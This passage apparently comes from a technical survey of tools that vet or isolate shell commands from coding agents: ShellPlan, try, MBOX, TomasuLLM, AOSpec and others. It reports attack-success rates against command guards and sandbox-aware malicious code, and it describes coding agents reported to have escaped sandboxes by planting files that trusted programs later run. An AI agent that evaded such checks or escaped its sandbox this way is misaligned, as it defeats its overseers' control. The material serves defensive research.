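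Commey's broker permits interpreters only inside a sandbox whose limits come from the same policy as the broker's decisions. ShellPlan leaves such limits to the host system and never loosens them when it approves a command.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

The ShellPlan results come from a preprint, and Jieyu Li built both the test and the remedy. The code and full proofs are due to appear only after the affected companies have had 90 days to fix the flaws *ParseGap* reports, so outsiders can't yet repeat the tests.

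Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack commands. Jieyu Li counted only commands that had a forbidden effect when Bash ran them, so attacks that would have failed anyway don't inflate the total. Most of the counted commands are machine-made variations, though. One collection of these supplied 2,685, while published security advisories supplied 33. A gate that refused everything would also admit no attacks, so its results on everyday commands matter too. On a separate set of these, ShellPlan escalated 12 of 161 that only read files, or about 7%, and admitted none of 316 that did more than read.

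In a second test, ten language models each attempted nine complete attack tasks and ten complete harmless ones, with different guards in place. No one was available to approve escalated commands, so these failed, and the agent could try another way.

| Guard | Successful attacks (of 90) | Standard tasks completed (of 60) | Tasks with unsupported syntax completed (of 40) | All harmless tasks completed (of 100) | Median checking time per task |
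|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 53 | 40 | 93 | 0 ms |
| Language model | 6 | 50 | 37 | 87 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 49 | 25 | 74 | 1.28 ms |

ShellPlan stopped every attack, but agents completed 74 of the harmless tasks, compared with 93 when they had no guard. Most of the loss came from four tasks whose instructions deliberately asked for features that ShellPlan doesn't support. These are common features, including `~`, the abbreviation for the home directory, and the variable that records whether the last command succeeded. On the standard programming tasks, agents completed four fewer with ShellPlan, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

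The six frontier models did much better under ShellPlan than the four smaller ones. They completed all 36 of their standard tasks and 56 of 60 harmless tasks overall, often by rewriting the refused command in simpler syntax. The smaller models completed 33 of 40 harmless tasks without a guard and 18 with ShellPlan. A team using a frontier model might hardly notice a drop in finished work, but 54 of the 100 harmless runs included at least one escalation, and each of those could have interrupted a person on duty.

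Other restrictions can reduce success by about as much. *Permission Denied* (2026) evaluated 12 coding agents under security rules like those companies commonly impose, such as limited network access and read-only file systems. Under the strictest rules, success fell by up to 18.3 percentage points. The tasks were different, so the comparison with ShellPlan's 19-point drop is only rough.

The language-model guard let through 6 of the 90 attacks and disrupted fewer harmless tasks. Given the size of the test, its result isn't far from ShellPlan's. The 95% confidence intervals for the rate of successful attacks overlap, since ShellPlan's runs up to 4.1% and the language model's starts at 3.1%. The two differ more clearly in speed. The language model took about six seconds per task, and ShellPlan took roughly a thousandth of a second. Using a model doesn't always take six seconds, however. This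 guard was a remote service, while the model that judged every command in the CARE tests took about 46 ms per command.

ShellPlan also rejected most test commands that changed ordinary project files. It admitted only 2 of 20 when the policy allowed writing in the project folder, and 4 under a more generous policy. It is therefore mainly useful for vetting read-only commands. This may matter less for an agent that edits files through a separate tool, but that tool would need its own check.

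### Recorded sessions and known mismatches

Jieyu Li also replayed 60 recorded sessions of agents working on real software projects, after fixing the predictions and scoring rules. In 48 sessions from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75%. In the other 12, from an agent called OpenHands, it admitted none of 108. Every OpenHands command began with `cd`, which changes the current directory, and ShellPlan doesn't support it.

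ShellPlan refused 221 read-only steps, 198 of them because it lacks support for `cd` or a specification for `nl`, a program that numbers lines. A specification for `nl` should be easy to add. Supporting `cd` means tracking the current directory from one command to the next, because every later path depends on it. Jing (2026) reports a related limit in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, where a gate that judges structured descriptions of actions also can't carry state from one statement to the next.

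Of the 348 commands that ShellPlan admitted under the read-only policy, 5 changed a file. In each case the file was the Git index, which the assumptions already allow for. Separately, Jieyu Li compared ShellPlan's output with Bash's, counting repeats of a command in the same state only once, and all 343 comparisons matched byte for byte.

Three mismatches remain. One affects security because an attacker could prepare a folder that Git treats as a repository but ShellPlan does not, and ShellPlan would then allow writes to the folder's settings. In follow-up tests with 52 commands, ShellPlan never ran the code that such settings can trigger, while Bash ran it 20 times. Another mismatch is in how ShellPlan prints a directory name that begins with two slashes.

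The third appeared among 1,523 commands from NL2Bash, of which ShellPlan admitted 434. It disproved Jieyu Li's advance prediction that no output would differ from Bash's:

`echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)`

In Bash, the nested `cat` reads what came through the pipe, and the command prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan gives `cat` an empty input, so the command prints `test=`. The command is harmless and both theorems hold for it. But the agent wrote it for Bash, and ShellPlan is in effect a new shell with its own bugs. It can therefore run exactly the plan it checked and still produce a result the agent didn't intend.

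## Running a command on a copy of the file system: try

ShellPlan refers a command such as `pytest` to a person, who can't tell from the command line what the project's tests will do. A trial run would give that person a list of the files that the tests changed.

The tool try, which produced the list of deletions in the `find` example, works with most Linux commands. The user types `try` before a command. When the command finishes, try lists the changes and lets the user choose whether to apply them. Lamprou and colleagues presented try in July 2026 at OSDI, a leading conference on operating systems. According to Brown CS's *Strong Representation At OSDI, Including Three Honors* (2026), their paper won one of the three best-paper awards given to the 136 accepted papers, and another award for its code and test materials. Both are public, so anyone can rerun the benchmarks, which isn't yet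 possible with ShellPlan.

### What the overlay records

The overlay comes from OverlayFS, a part of the Linux kernel that presents several directories as one. The *lower directory* holds the user's real files. The *upper directory* starts empty and receives every change. The command runs on a merged view of the two. OverlayFS looks for each file in the upper directory first and checks the lower one only if the upper has no entry for it.

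Suppose a script adds a line to `notes.txt`, deletes `draft.txt`, creates `final.txt` and leaves `photo.jpg` alone. Afterwards the directories look like this:

| File | Lower directory | Upper directory | What the script sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes.txt` | old version | new version | new version |
| `draft.txt` | file | deletion marker | no file |
| `final.txt` | no file | file | file |
| `photo.jpg` | file | no entry | original file |

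When the script first writes to `notes.txt`, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper directory, and the script changes the copy. When the script deletes `draft.txt`, OverlayFS creates a special file called a *whiteout* in the upper directory to hide anything of the same name below it. Without the whiteout, the original `draft.txt` would still be visible.

A script might also delete a folder and create a new one with the same name. OverlayFS then marks the new folder as *opaque*. According to the Linux kernel documentation, OverlayFS ignores any lower folder with the same name as an opaque one, so the old contents don't reappear.

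So try never has to copy the whole file system. It can start quickly on a full disk, and it needs extra space only for the files that the command changes. However, it copies each of those files in full, even if the command changes only a single letter.

### A private view for one command

Normally only an administrator can set up an overlay. To let an ordinary user do so, try uses *namespaces*, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own version of a system resource. Inside its user namespace, the command appears to have an administrator's powers, but outside that namespace it has only the rights of the person who started it. A mount namespace makes the overlay visible only to the command, and a process namespace keeps the command from seeing or signalling programs outside the trial. Any program the command starts joins the same namespaces, so its changes go to the same upper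 directory. A trial of `pytest` would therefore also capture the changes the test files make.

OverlayFS doesn't allow the upper directory to overlap with the lower one, which rules out a single overlay for the whole file system, so try makes a separate overlay for each top-level directory, such as `/home` and `/etc`. It adds a few device files that programs use, then runs the command with the assembled view as its root directory. If another disk is attached inside one of these directories, OverlayFS would leave it out, so try first combines the contents using a second tool, mergerfs.

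The `-i` option hides chosen files from the command. It puts whiteouts for them in an extra layer just above the real files, so the command behaves as if they didn't exist.

The upper directory shows what the command changed, but not what it read or the order in which it did things. To see those, the user can turn on system-call tracing with `-t`. To save time, the tracer records each time a program opens a file but skips the reads and writes that follow. It also records failed attempts to open a file, because a program may behave differently when, for example, its configuration file is missing. A user who wants to know whether an installer opened a private key would need this trace.

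### Applying some of the changes

If the user accepts the changes, try moves each new version from the upper directory over the original and deletes every file that has a whiteout.

The user can also accept part of the list. binpash's *try*, the introduction that comes with the software, shows a trial of the installer for the Rust programming language, which left 1.2 GB of files in the upper directory. Most of the listed files belong to Rust itself, but the list also includes `.profile` and `.bashrc`, which control how the user's shell starts. A user who wants Rust but prefers to edit those two files by hand can use an option to leave them out of the commit.

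A selection can be inconsistent, for example if it includes a new file but not the new folder that contains it. In that case try gives a warning, and the user can choose again because the captured changes are still on disk.

Changes can also stay in storage while another command runs on top of them. Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a programmer who compiles a file in one trial and links the result into a program in a second trial. The second command can read the compiled file even though it isn't on the real file system yet.

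Several students have wrapped a whole agent session in try and inspected all the file changes before committing any. This helps with harm that builds up over several steps, which CARE misses because it checks each command separately. Lamprou and colleagues report that this was useful when an agent acted on misleading information from a web page, although try had no control over the agent's emails and other messages.

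### How delete.sh chooses the wrong folder

The cleanup script mentioned earlier, `delete.sh`, shows why running a script can be easier than predicting what it will do. In Lamprou and colleagues' example, a user asks a language model for a script that empties the folder it is stored in. To find that folder, the script runs a nested command that takes the path the user typed to start the script, cuts off the last slash and everything after it, changes to the directory that remains, and prints that directory's full name. This output becomes the first part of the path to delete.

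Suppose a user, Ana, keeps the script in `/home/ana/old`. If she runs it as `/home/ana/old/delete.sh`, the script removes the file name from that path to get the folder, then empties the folder, as she wanted.

If Ana is already in the folder, she may type `sh delete.sh`. This path has no slash, so the script cuts nothing off and tries to change to a directory called `delete.sh`, which fails because `delete.sh` is a file. The nested command then stops without printing anything. This leaves the script with an empty name to put in front of `/*`, and `/*` by itself stands for everything at the top of the file system. The script then deletes whatever Ana has permission to write.

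To predict this, a parsing check would have to read the script and account for both the path Ana typed and what happens after the change of directory fails.

In a trial run, the shell does the expansion as usual, but the deletions take effect only in the merged view. Whiteouts in the upper directory record the deletions, and Ana's files stay where they are. The list she sees begins with `/home` and `/etc`, both marked as deleted, and she can decline the changes.

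The list shows only what the script does when started this way. If Ana had run the trial with the full path, she would have seen the files she wanted to delete and had no reason to worry. She might then have typed the short form the next day without `try`.

### Twenty-five benchmarks

Lamprou and colleagues tested try on 25 tasks in five groups. For each task, they checked whether try captured the effects of ordinary execution and produced the same output. They also checked whether the files were the same after a commit by comparing checksums (short values computed from a file's contents) across the whole file system. They compared running times with try, without it, and with Docker, a widely used container system.

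| Group | Tasks | Time relative to the baseline | Speed-up over Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts from a language model | Find, compress, search and sort files | 1.1–1.9× | 1.3–225.7× |
| Dependency tracking | Scripts with many connected steps | 1.0–1.7× | 1.1–18.7× |
| Third-party code | Git projects with risky hooks | 1.0–1.3× | 1.4–4.2× |
| Dry runs | Commands with their own preview mode | 4.9–82.6× | 1.2–3.2× |
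| Specification mining | Many variations of five standard commands | 1.7–8.3× | 1.6–2.2× |

The results matched in all 25 tasks, and try captured every relevant change to files. The scripts in the first group came from ChatGPT. One changed the timestamps of 10,000 files and took 1.4 times as long under try, and another sorted a file of 10 million lines and took 1.1 times as long.

Lamprou and colleagues attribute the higher ratios to OverlayFS copying many files into the upper directory, but that can't be the full explanation. The highest ratio in this group, 1.9, belongs to a script that saves the error lines from a single log file, and a script that only lists file names took 1.3 times as long. These tasks may be short enough for the fixed overhead of a trial to matter.

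The researchers used the traces to find which steps of a script need the results of earlier ones. They confirmed by hand and through repeated runs that the traces included all the real dependencies. A system called hS uses `try` to run the steps of a script out of order and discard the results of any step that started too soon. In the best case, it made a script 9.3 times faster.

The third group is five projects with *hooks*, scripts that Git runs automatically, here before it saves a new version. Lamprou and colleagues included an attack that tried to copy the machine's list of user accounts into the project's README file. They had hidden the list with `-i`, so the attack found nothing to copy, and the legitimate work finished correctly. This test provides little evidence about unexpected attacks, because they knew in advance which file to hide.

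Specification mining means running a command many times with different options to learn what it reads and writes. Lamprou and colleagues made 1,562 such runs with five commands, including `cp`, which copies files, and `rm`, which deletes them. The resulting descriptions matched or extended ones that people had written by hand. SaSh depends on descriptions like these.

The benchmarks are good evidence that try captures file changes made by ordinary programs. But no one measured how often users spot one harmful deletion in a list of hundreds of harmless changes, and that rate determines how many false allows the tool will produce in practice.

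### Where the time goes

A short trial spends most of its time on setup and cleanup. A program that did nothing took 165 milliseconds under try, including 42 for the overlays and 37 for creating directories. That is several hundred times as long as CARE's fixed rules take to check a command, although the tests ran on different machines. It is far less than the language-model guard took per task in the ShellPlan tests.

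Commands that create many files have more overhead. A program that wrote 10,000 tiny files took 11 seconds in total, including 6.3 seconds to leave the namespace after the program had finished. Any trial takes at least as long as the command, so a user who wants to vet an hour-long build has to wait about an hour for the list. If they commit the result, they don't have to run the build again.

try's speed-ups over Docker look so large because of how Lamprou and colleagues set up the comparison. For each task, they created a container, copied the input files into it, ran the command, copied the results out and removed the container. The 225.7-fold speed-up comes from a script that lists text files in 100 directories of 10,000 files each. Under try, the script could read these files in place. A container with direct access to the same folders would also avoid the copying, but if it had write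 permission, its changes would reach the real files at once.

### Built-in dry runs

Some commands have their own preview mode, usually called a *dry run*. With an option such as `--dry-run` or `-n`, they report what they would do without doing it. Janetakis, who writes about command-line tools, urges other developers to add such modes so people can see what is about to happen.

The accuracy of a dry run depends on how its programmer wrote it, because the preview follows a separate path through the code. When Lamprou and colleagues compared five dry-run modes with trial runs, the reported effects agreed in all but two cases. One difference was in presentation, because try reports a renamed file as a deletion and a creation. The other occurred when the user asked `rsync` to keep a log file. The log from the dry run omitted some effects, while try captured and reported all of them.

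Lamprou and colleagues write that try took between 1.0 and 8.3 times as long as ordinary execution, yet their results include ratios of 69.8 for `git clean`, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking, and 82.6 for `patch`, which applies a set of edits. These ratios are higher because the baseline for this group was the command's own dry run, which skips the real work. The dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average, compared with 0.26 seconds for a trial under try.

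The stated range fits the other 23 results, but Lamprou and colleagues should have mentioned these two exceptions beside it. The paper doesn't measure how much try slows down an actual `patch`, and the large ratios don't show it. Someone who uses try in place of a dry run waits about a quarter of a second, and the command needs no preview mode.

### Partial isolation and its consequences

A command running in a semisolate can still read the user's real files and, unless the user adds `-x`, access the network. binpash warns people not to use try for commands they don't already trust.

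One of the paper's examples seems to contradict this advice. In it, a developer uses try to run the tests of `node-ipc`, a JavaScript library whose earlier versions contained code that modified critical system files. The developer sees the user accounts file and the Bash program on the list of changes, and can refuse them.

The overlay captures the damage here because the code changes files and isn't written to evade try. If the library had sent the developer's passwords to a stranger instead, the list might have looked normal. The developer can't know beforehand which kind of code a library contains, so it is safer to follow binpash's warning and use stronger isolation, such as the Codex sandbox.

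The barrier also changes how some commands behave. A command under try can't switch to another user or work on files that belong to other users, even though it appears to be running as an administrator, so it may fail in the trial and succeed for real. A command that writes to a file its owner has marked as read-only may succeed in the trial and fail for real, because Linux lets an administrator write to such a file. Signals don't cross the barrier, so a script that tells a running web server to reload its settings won't reach the server.

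Quotation marks cause another difference. If a user types `try bash -c "echo a"`, try passes the words on without the quotation marks, and Bash prints an empty line instead of `a`. binpash has no plans to change this. The trial can therefore run a different command from the one the user intended, which is much the same problem that ShellPlan avoids by not reading a command twice.

The list of changes can also be too long to check easily. Users told Lamprou and colleagues that they often rejected a trial because the command had written outside the expected folder or changed more files than expected. One command, for instance, made every file in a folder executable. These are sensible signs of trouble, but they are easy to miss after an installation that adds thousands of files. An add-on sends the list to a language model, which summarises it and points out sensitive directories, but the user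 then depends on the model not to leave out an important line.

### Two earlier tools

The idea of running a program on layered files and committing the changes later is at least 13 years old. Kim and Zeldovich (2013), in *Practical and Effective Sandboxing for Non-root Users*, presented MBOX, which gives the user a similar choice at the end of a run. It doesn't use a file system in the kernel to build the layers. Instead, MBOX intercepts the program's system calls and rewrites the paths in them:

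- If the program has already changed the file, the new path leads to the private copy.
- If the program has deleted the file, the new path leads to a place where no file exists.
- If the program is about to change the file for the first time, MBOX makes a private copy and directs the program to it.

Rewriting paths creates a check-to-use gap. Part of a hostile program could replace the path in memory after MBOX checks it but before the kernel reads it. To prevent this, MBOX puts the new path in memory that the program can't write to, and kills the program if it tries to alter that protection.

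How much MBOX slows a program depends on how often the program makes system calls that MBOX has to intercept. In Kim and Zeldovich's tests, a mathematical calculation took 0.1% longer under MBOX, and a parallel build of the Linux kernel took 45.2% longer. Intercepting every system call would have been much slower. When they unpacked the kernel's source files, MBOX had to stop only 90,000 of 543,000 calls, because it could ignore reads and writes to files that the program had already opened.

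MBOX has some features that try lacks by default. It summarises the program's network connections and records a hash of each original file to detect changes made before the commit. Lamprou and colleagues say that MBOX doesn't support stacking, although Kim and Zeldovich describe running one program on top of the files left by another.

Kim and Zeldovich also make a bolder claim, that MBOX can safely run unknown programs with the network switched off. They expected that combining namespaces, then new, with a union file system (the type to which OverlayFS belongs) could produce an efficient layered file system, though it would not support all of MBOX's uses. try essentially works this way.

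A simpler tool, called *maybe*, has no layers. According to its Debian manual page (Kitt, 2016), it intercepts a program's attempts to change files and reports success to the program without making the changes. According to the project's GitHub page, it replaces the system call with an invalid one that does nothing, then alters the result to indicate success.

The false reports can mislead the program. Suppose a script creates a folder called `scratch`, moves into it and deletes everything there. Under maybe, the script is told that the folder exists but can't move into it. If it doesn't check for this failure, it tries to delete the files in the folder where it started. The tool blocks those deletions too, so nothing is lost, but the user sees a list of deletions that would never happen in a real run. Under try, `scratch` exists in the upper directory and the script behaves normally. The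 page for a newer tool called consequence on PyPI, Python's public package index, gives the same reason for keeping a program's writes in an overlay: programs often read back what they have just written.

Kitt warns against using `maybe` on untrusted code because it blocks only a few system calls. `maybe` also doesn't capture changes to commit later, so if the user approves the list, it runs the command again with the filter off. This second run may do something different.

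## Applying the result of a trial run: TomasuLLM

Once a user approves the list of changes from a trial run, a tool can either apply the changes it recorded, as `try` does, or run the command again without protection, as `maybe` does. The two methods give the same result only if the command would do the same thing a second time, which depends on what has changed since the trial.

### A third file appears

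Suppose Ana does a trial run of the earlier `find` command in her project folder, and the list shows two deletions, `tmp.log` and `old_tmp.txt`. Before she approves the deletions, another program saves `tmp_results` in the same folder.

If the tool applies the recorded changes, `tmp_results` survives. If it runs the command again, `find` deletes all three files.

Ana could have wanted either result. If she wanted the folder free of temporary files, applying the recorded changes leaves one behind, but she can start another trial to delete it. If she agreed only to the two deletions she saw, the second run has deleted a file without her approval, and she may not be able to recover it. Applying the recorded changes is therefore the safer default for vetting.

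But recorded changes can go out of date. Suppose a script reads a price list and writes an invoice, and someone corrects a price between the trial and the commit. The tool would then commit an invoice with the old price. To prevent this, it needs *commit validation*, a check that the recorded changes still fit the current state.

### What counts as a conflict

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, worked out rules for this problem eight years before MBOX. Their system lets a program read the real files but redirects its writes to private storage, much as try does. For the commit, they borrowed from database theory, treating everything the program did in the trial as one transaction and everything other programs did in the meantime as another. They compared three rules for deciding when a tool may commit without asking anyone.

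*Noninterference*, the strictest rule, forbids the commit if either transaction changed something the other read or changed. This causes needless conflicts. For example, if another program updates a file before the trial reads it, the trial has used the current version, but the rule still forbids the commit.

*Serializability*, the usual standard for databases, requires the outcome to match what would have happened if the two transactions had run one after the other, in either order. That is too permissive here. Suppose Ana edits a report during a trial while a colleague deletes the original. Serializability allows the edit to come first and the deletion second, which leaves no report, so Ana would approve the file she sees on her screen and then lose it.

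Sun and colleagues chose a third rule, which accepts only the order in which the trial comes last. The commit must leave the files as if the whole trial had taken place at that moment. This holds if every file *f* that the trial read satisfies one condition:

last change to *f* outside the trial < first reading of *f* in the trial

Unix file systems already store the time of a file's last change, so the tool doesn't have to monitor other programs. In the invoice example, someone changed the price list after the script had read it, so the condition fails. The user can then discard the results, repeat the trial or resolve the conflict by hand. Repeating the trial will often work, because the conflict may come from something infrequent, such as a scheduled job.

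The basic rule would still block too many commits, so the researchers added two exceptions. If the trial and an outside program both added lines to a log file, the tool can keep both sets of lines. If an outside program creates a file in a directory the trial used, this counts as a conflict only when the trial had looked up a file of that name.

The exception for directories seems to miss Ana's third file. `find` lists the whole folder, so it wouldn't look up `tmp_results`, which didn't exist during the trial. The tool would report no conflict and delete two files, although the command would delete three if it ran at that moment. Ana probably prefers this outcome, but it isn't the one the rule is meant to guarantee.

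The rule can also permit deleting `tmp.log` after a colleague has saved new work in it, because deleting a file doesn't depend on its contents and a fresh run would have destroyed the work too. MBOX's hashes of the original files would reveal the change.

If a program renames `a` to `b` and then edits it, applying the changes by copying only the changed files would create `b` but leave `a` in place. Repeating every recorded operation in order would be correct but slow. Sun and colleagues instead kept each file's final contents and a short record of the names to add or remove. On a benchmark that creates and deletes many files, this cut the commit time from 225 seconds to 0.07. The tool also locks the affected files during the commit so that other programs can't use a half-finished result.

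In one test, the researchers upgraded a web server inside the trial environment and tested the new version while the old one kept serving visitors. When they tried to commit the upgrade, some files conflicted, including the server's logs. They left out the trial's log entries and committed everything else. A person had to decide this, because only someone who knows what the files are for can tell which changes can be discarded.

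### Running an agent's next command early

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, September 2026 preprint) uses trial runs to make coding agents faster. An agent normally waits for each command's output before deciding what to do next, so it may be idle for minutes while a long set of tests runs. TomasuLLM uses this time to guess the agent's next commands and run them early on copies of the files. No policy is involved, and no one reviews the changes. But TomasuLLM must not give the agent a stale result, so it needs a strict form of commit validation.

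A small language model predicts the next command, and a second model predicts that command's output. The first model can then use the predicted output to propose the following command without waiting for the real output. Each proposed command actually runs, in its own overlay. The predicted output never reaches the agent and only helps with further predictions.

When the agent issues its next command, TomasuLLM looks for a finished trial of the same command and performs four checks:

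- **Action:** The command, its arguments, the working directory and the environment must match what the agent issued.
- **Dependencies:** Every file that the command read must be unchanged, and every file that it looked for without success must still be missing.
- **Observation:** The output must match the record from the trial and fit a standard form for that kind of tool. For a test run, the form keeps the exit status and the names of failed tests but drops details such as the duration.
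- **Effects:** It must still be possible to apply the recorded changes, and the state afterwards must match a checksum from the trial.

TomasuLLM reuses the result only if all four checks pass. In one recorded session, it checked the syntax of a file early, and the agent then edited that file. The dependency check failed, so TomasuLLM discarded the result and ran the syntax check again.

TomasuLLM records all this by tracing the system calls of the command and any programs it starts. Like try's tracer, it also records failed attempts to open a file, so the dependency check fails if someone creates a missing settings file after the trial. If the command's overlay was made directly from the current state, the overlay becomes the new state. If there have been other commits since, TomasuLLM can *replay* the recorded changes, which means applying them to a copy of the current state and checking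 the result without rerunning the command. If neither method works, it runs the command again.

### Where the tracing stops

The four checks work only if what a command reads determines its output and effects, and the trace records everything it reads. TomasuLLM therefore doesn't reuse results from a command it can't trace completely. Yu and colleagues call such a command a *speculation barrier*, and it runs only when the agent issues it, in the normal order. Examples are commands that depend on remote services or a database's internal state, and commands that send messages over a network.

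A running server may still be using code that it loaded before the files changed, so TomasuLLM records which version the server has loaded. If the agent needs to restart the server before a test, TomasuLLM can prepare the overlay for that test early but waits for the restart before running the test.

The normal tracing rules also don't cover directory listings, the clock or sources of randomness. If one of them could affect the result and TomasuLLM can't capture it, the command becomes a barrier. Ana's `find` command depends on a directory listing, so TomasuLLM might well not reuse the result of the trial run. It would then run the command for real and delete all three files, without showing anyone a new list.

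That is reasonable for a tool built only for speed, since the agent had already decided to run the command. A vetting tool could use the same four checks but would need to do something else when they fail, such as starting a new trial and asking the user again.

### How much faster, and how often wrong

The researchers compared TomasuLLM with the same agent running one command at a time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share of time spent on tools | Median tool call | Speed-up |
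|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 35% | 2.1 s | 1.31× |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28 | 40% | 8.5 s | 1.35× |
| SWE-Marathon | 18 | 24% | 12 s | 1.27× |

Seven of the SWE-Marathon tasks reached a six-hour limit, so for those the researchers compared how long each version took to make the same progress.

The possible gain is limited because TomasuLLM reduces only the time spent waiting for tools. If tools account for a fraction *f* of the total time, removing all of that time would give

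maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

For SWE-bench Verified, this is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. The individual SWE-Marathon results follow the same pattern. A task that spent 74% of its time on tools ran 2.07 times as fast, and one that spent 3.6% ran 1.03 times as fast.

Elsewhere the paper reports larger speed-ups that don't agree with each other. In tests based on ten recorded sessions, the full system took 0.58 of the original time, or about 1.7 times as fast, but another table lists a speed-up of 2.05. The results from complete tasks are more useful because they include all the overhead of running the system.

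TomasuLLM used 56% more processor time in its sandboxes and needed a second graphics processor for its guesses, though it could use only 42% of that processor. The researchers estimate that it used about 2.1 seconds of extra computing for each second it saved.

To look for errors, the researchers sampled one in ten of the tool calls from the SWE-Marathon runs. The resulting 4,010 validation records contained no *false accepts*, meaning reused results that differ from what an ordinary run would have produced. With no errors in 4,010 cases, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 / 4,010, or 0.075%. The researchers don't say how they checked that each accepted result was correct, for instance whether they ran the command again and compared the results. SWE-bench Verified provides indirect but encouraging evidence, since the agent solved 41.7% of the tasks both with and without TomasuLLM.

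The researchers also planted 20 hidden dependencies to test whether TomasuLLM would detect them. These included a file that changed after the trial, a missing file that someone later created, and output that contained the time or a random value. TomasuLLM rejected or delayed the early result in every case. The test was small, and the researchers chose faults that their design was meant to handle, but it shows that the checks can block an early result when they should.

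A false accept is a different error from a false allow. If an agent issues a command that deletes the wrong folder, TomasuLLM can reuse an accurate trial of that deletion, and this would not count as a false accept. The tests also ran in sandboxes created for each task, where the agent made most of the changes. On Ana's computer, other people and programs may change files at any time, including between the last check and the commit.

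### A simpler rule in AOSpec

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, describe another system that runs an agent's likely commands early. AOSpec gives every version of the file system a unique identifier computed from its contents, rather than tracking which files each command reads. It reuses a trial only if the agent issues exactly the same command and the file system is still the version the trial started from.

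Under AOSpec's rule, any change makes the trial unusable, even a correction to a text file that the command never opened. TomasuLLM could keep the result in that case. But AOSpec's rule handles Ana's third file correctly, because `tmp_results` changes the version and a tool can detect this without knowing how `find` works. If trials are short and few other programs are running, AOSpec's simpler rule may be the better choice for vetting.

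AOSpec cut total time by an average of 11.8% to 32.5% on Terminal-Bench, with the largest savings when the language model generates text fastest. Chen and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying recorded sessions, and they didn't report an audit of reused results like the one for TomasuLLM. Their rule also covers only files, so a command that reads the clock or contacts a remote server could give a different result even when both conditions hold.

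AOSpec never runs a command early if it can't isolate the command's effects. If an agent is likely to send an email, for example, AOSpec waits until the agent issues the command. This rule prevents AOSpec from sending an email that the agent never asked for, but it doesn't vet the emails that the agent does ask for.

So a user gets no preview of some effects that are especially hard to undo. Sun and colleagues suggested a partial solution, a stand-in mail service that would accept messages during the trial and deliver them only at the commit. They didn't build it, and they noted that it wouldn't work for a program that expects a reply.

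### Consistent changes that are still unsafe

Commit validation can show that a result is up to date, but not that it is harmless. Suppose an installer creates a random password and displays it during the trial. The password Ana wrote down will work if the tool applies the recorded changes, but if the tool runs the installer again, the installer will create a different one, even if no file has changed. A script that depends on the clock may also behave differently on the second run.

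Malicious code can do this on purpose. Sun and colleagues point out that some of it looks for signs of a sandbox and behaves well if it finds them, so that the user will trust it and run it normally. They propose making trial runs convenient enough that people use them every time. This works for a program that people only run in a trial. But in another of their tests, the researchers installed a web browser in the trial environment, committed the installation and from then on used the browser outside. Malicious code hidden in a program installed this way could do harm once the program runs outside the trial environment.

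The program can also interfere with the inspection. If it replaces the file-comparison tool during the trial, and the user then runs that tool inside the trial environment, the tool may hide the harmful changes. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend running such tools outside the environment, with read-only access to the results.

Even a user who sees an accurate list may not recognise what a file will do later. The researchers tested this by adding an attack to a photo-album program. During the trial, the program changed a file that controls who can log in to the machine. The researchers noticed the change and rejected the run, but they knew what to look for. The change would have done no harm until someone used the new access.

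Other files become dangerous when a trusted program runs them. The Rust installer's changes to `.bashrc`, for example, take effect the next time the user opens a shell, outside any trial. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reported that four popular coding agents had written files inside their sandboxes that trusted programs outside could later run.

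Commit validation can't prevent this, because the file may be exactly what the trial produced and nothing else may have changed. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends blocking an agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are, because such files can start programs outside the sandbox. A trial-run tool could similarly leave startup files, Git hooks and similar files out of the commit unless the user approves each one separately. The tool would have to keep a list of such files and update it as the user installs new software.

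## Undoing actions already taken: DeltaBox and Planarian

Unlike a trial run with try, rollback lets the command change the real files straight away, while the system saves enough information to restore them later. The user can carry on working without reviewing a list first. But any damage lasts at least until someone notices it, and restoring the files may not repair all of it.

### Ordinary and inverse overlays

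*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches in its design for a shell that uses a language model to turn plain-English requests into scripts. The paper is a proposal and contains no measurements.

An *inverse overlay* reverses the ordinary kind that try uses. It lets the command change the real file and stores the old version separately. Suppose a script edits Ana's `notes.txt`:

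| | Ordinary overlay | Inverse overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Real file after the script runs | old version | new version |
| Separate layer | new version | old version |
| To keep the change | copy the new version over the old one | delete the saved old version |
| To reject the change | delete the new version | copy the old version back |

With an ordinary overlay, Ana's other programs see the old notes until she commits the new ones, which she then can't reject. If she puts off the decision for many commands, their overlays pile up, and the system may have to search each one in turn to find a file. Some changes, such as those to kernel settings that Linux presents as files, have no effect in an overlay.

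With an inverse overlay, Ana can use the new notes in every program and still go back to the old ones next week. The saved versions don't slow anything down, because programs never have to look through them. They take up disk space, so Gyawali and colleagues suggest deleting the oldest ones when space runs short.

The longer Ana waits to undo a change, the more likely it is that later work depends on it. NaSh would number the versions of each file, so it could warn her if a later command had changed the file she wants to restore. But version numbers aren't enough to detect every conflict. If one command installs a package and the next installs a second package that depends on it, undoing only the first command leaves the package manager in an inconsistent state.

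*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them. It also saves snapshots along the way, so the agent can undo its own mistakes before the user sees the result. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent treated the changes as part of its task, but the user could still reject them.

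### Restoring files and memory together

DeltaBox, which Dong, Du and colleagues first described in a May 2026 preprint, lets agents quickly return to an earlier state. It is designed for agents that solve problems by searching, for example by trying one repair to a program, running the tests, then returning to an earlier point to try another. The agent works inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so its changes don't affect the user's own machine.

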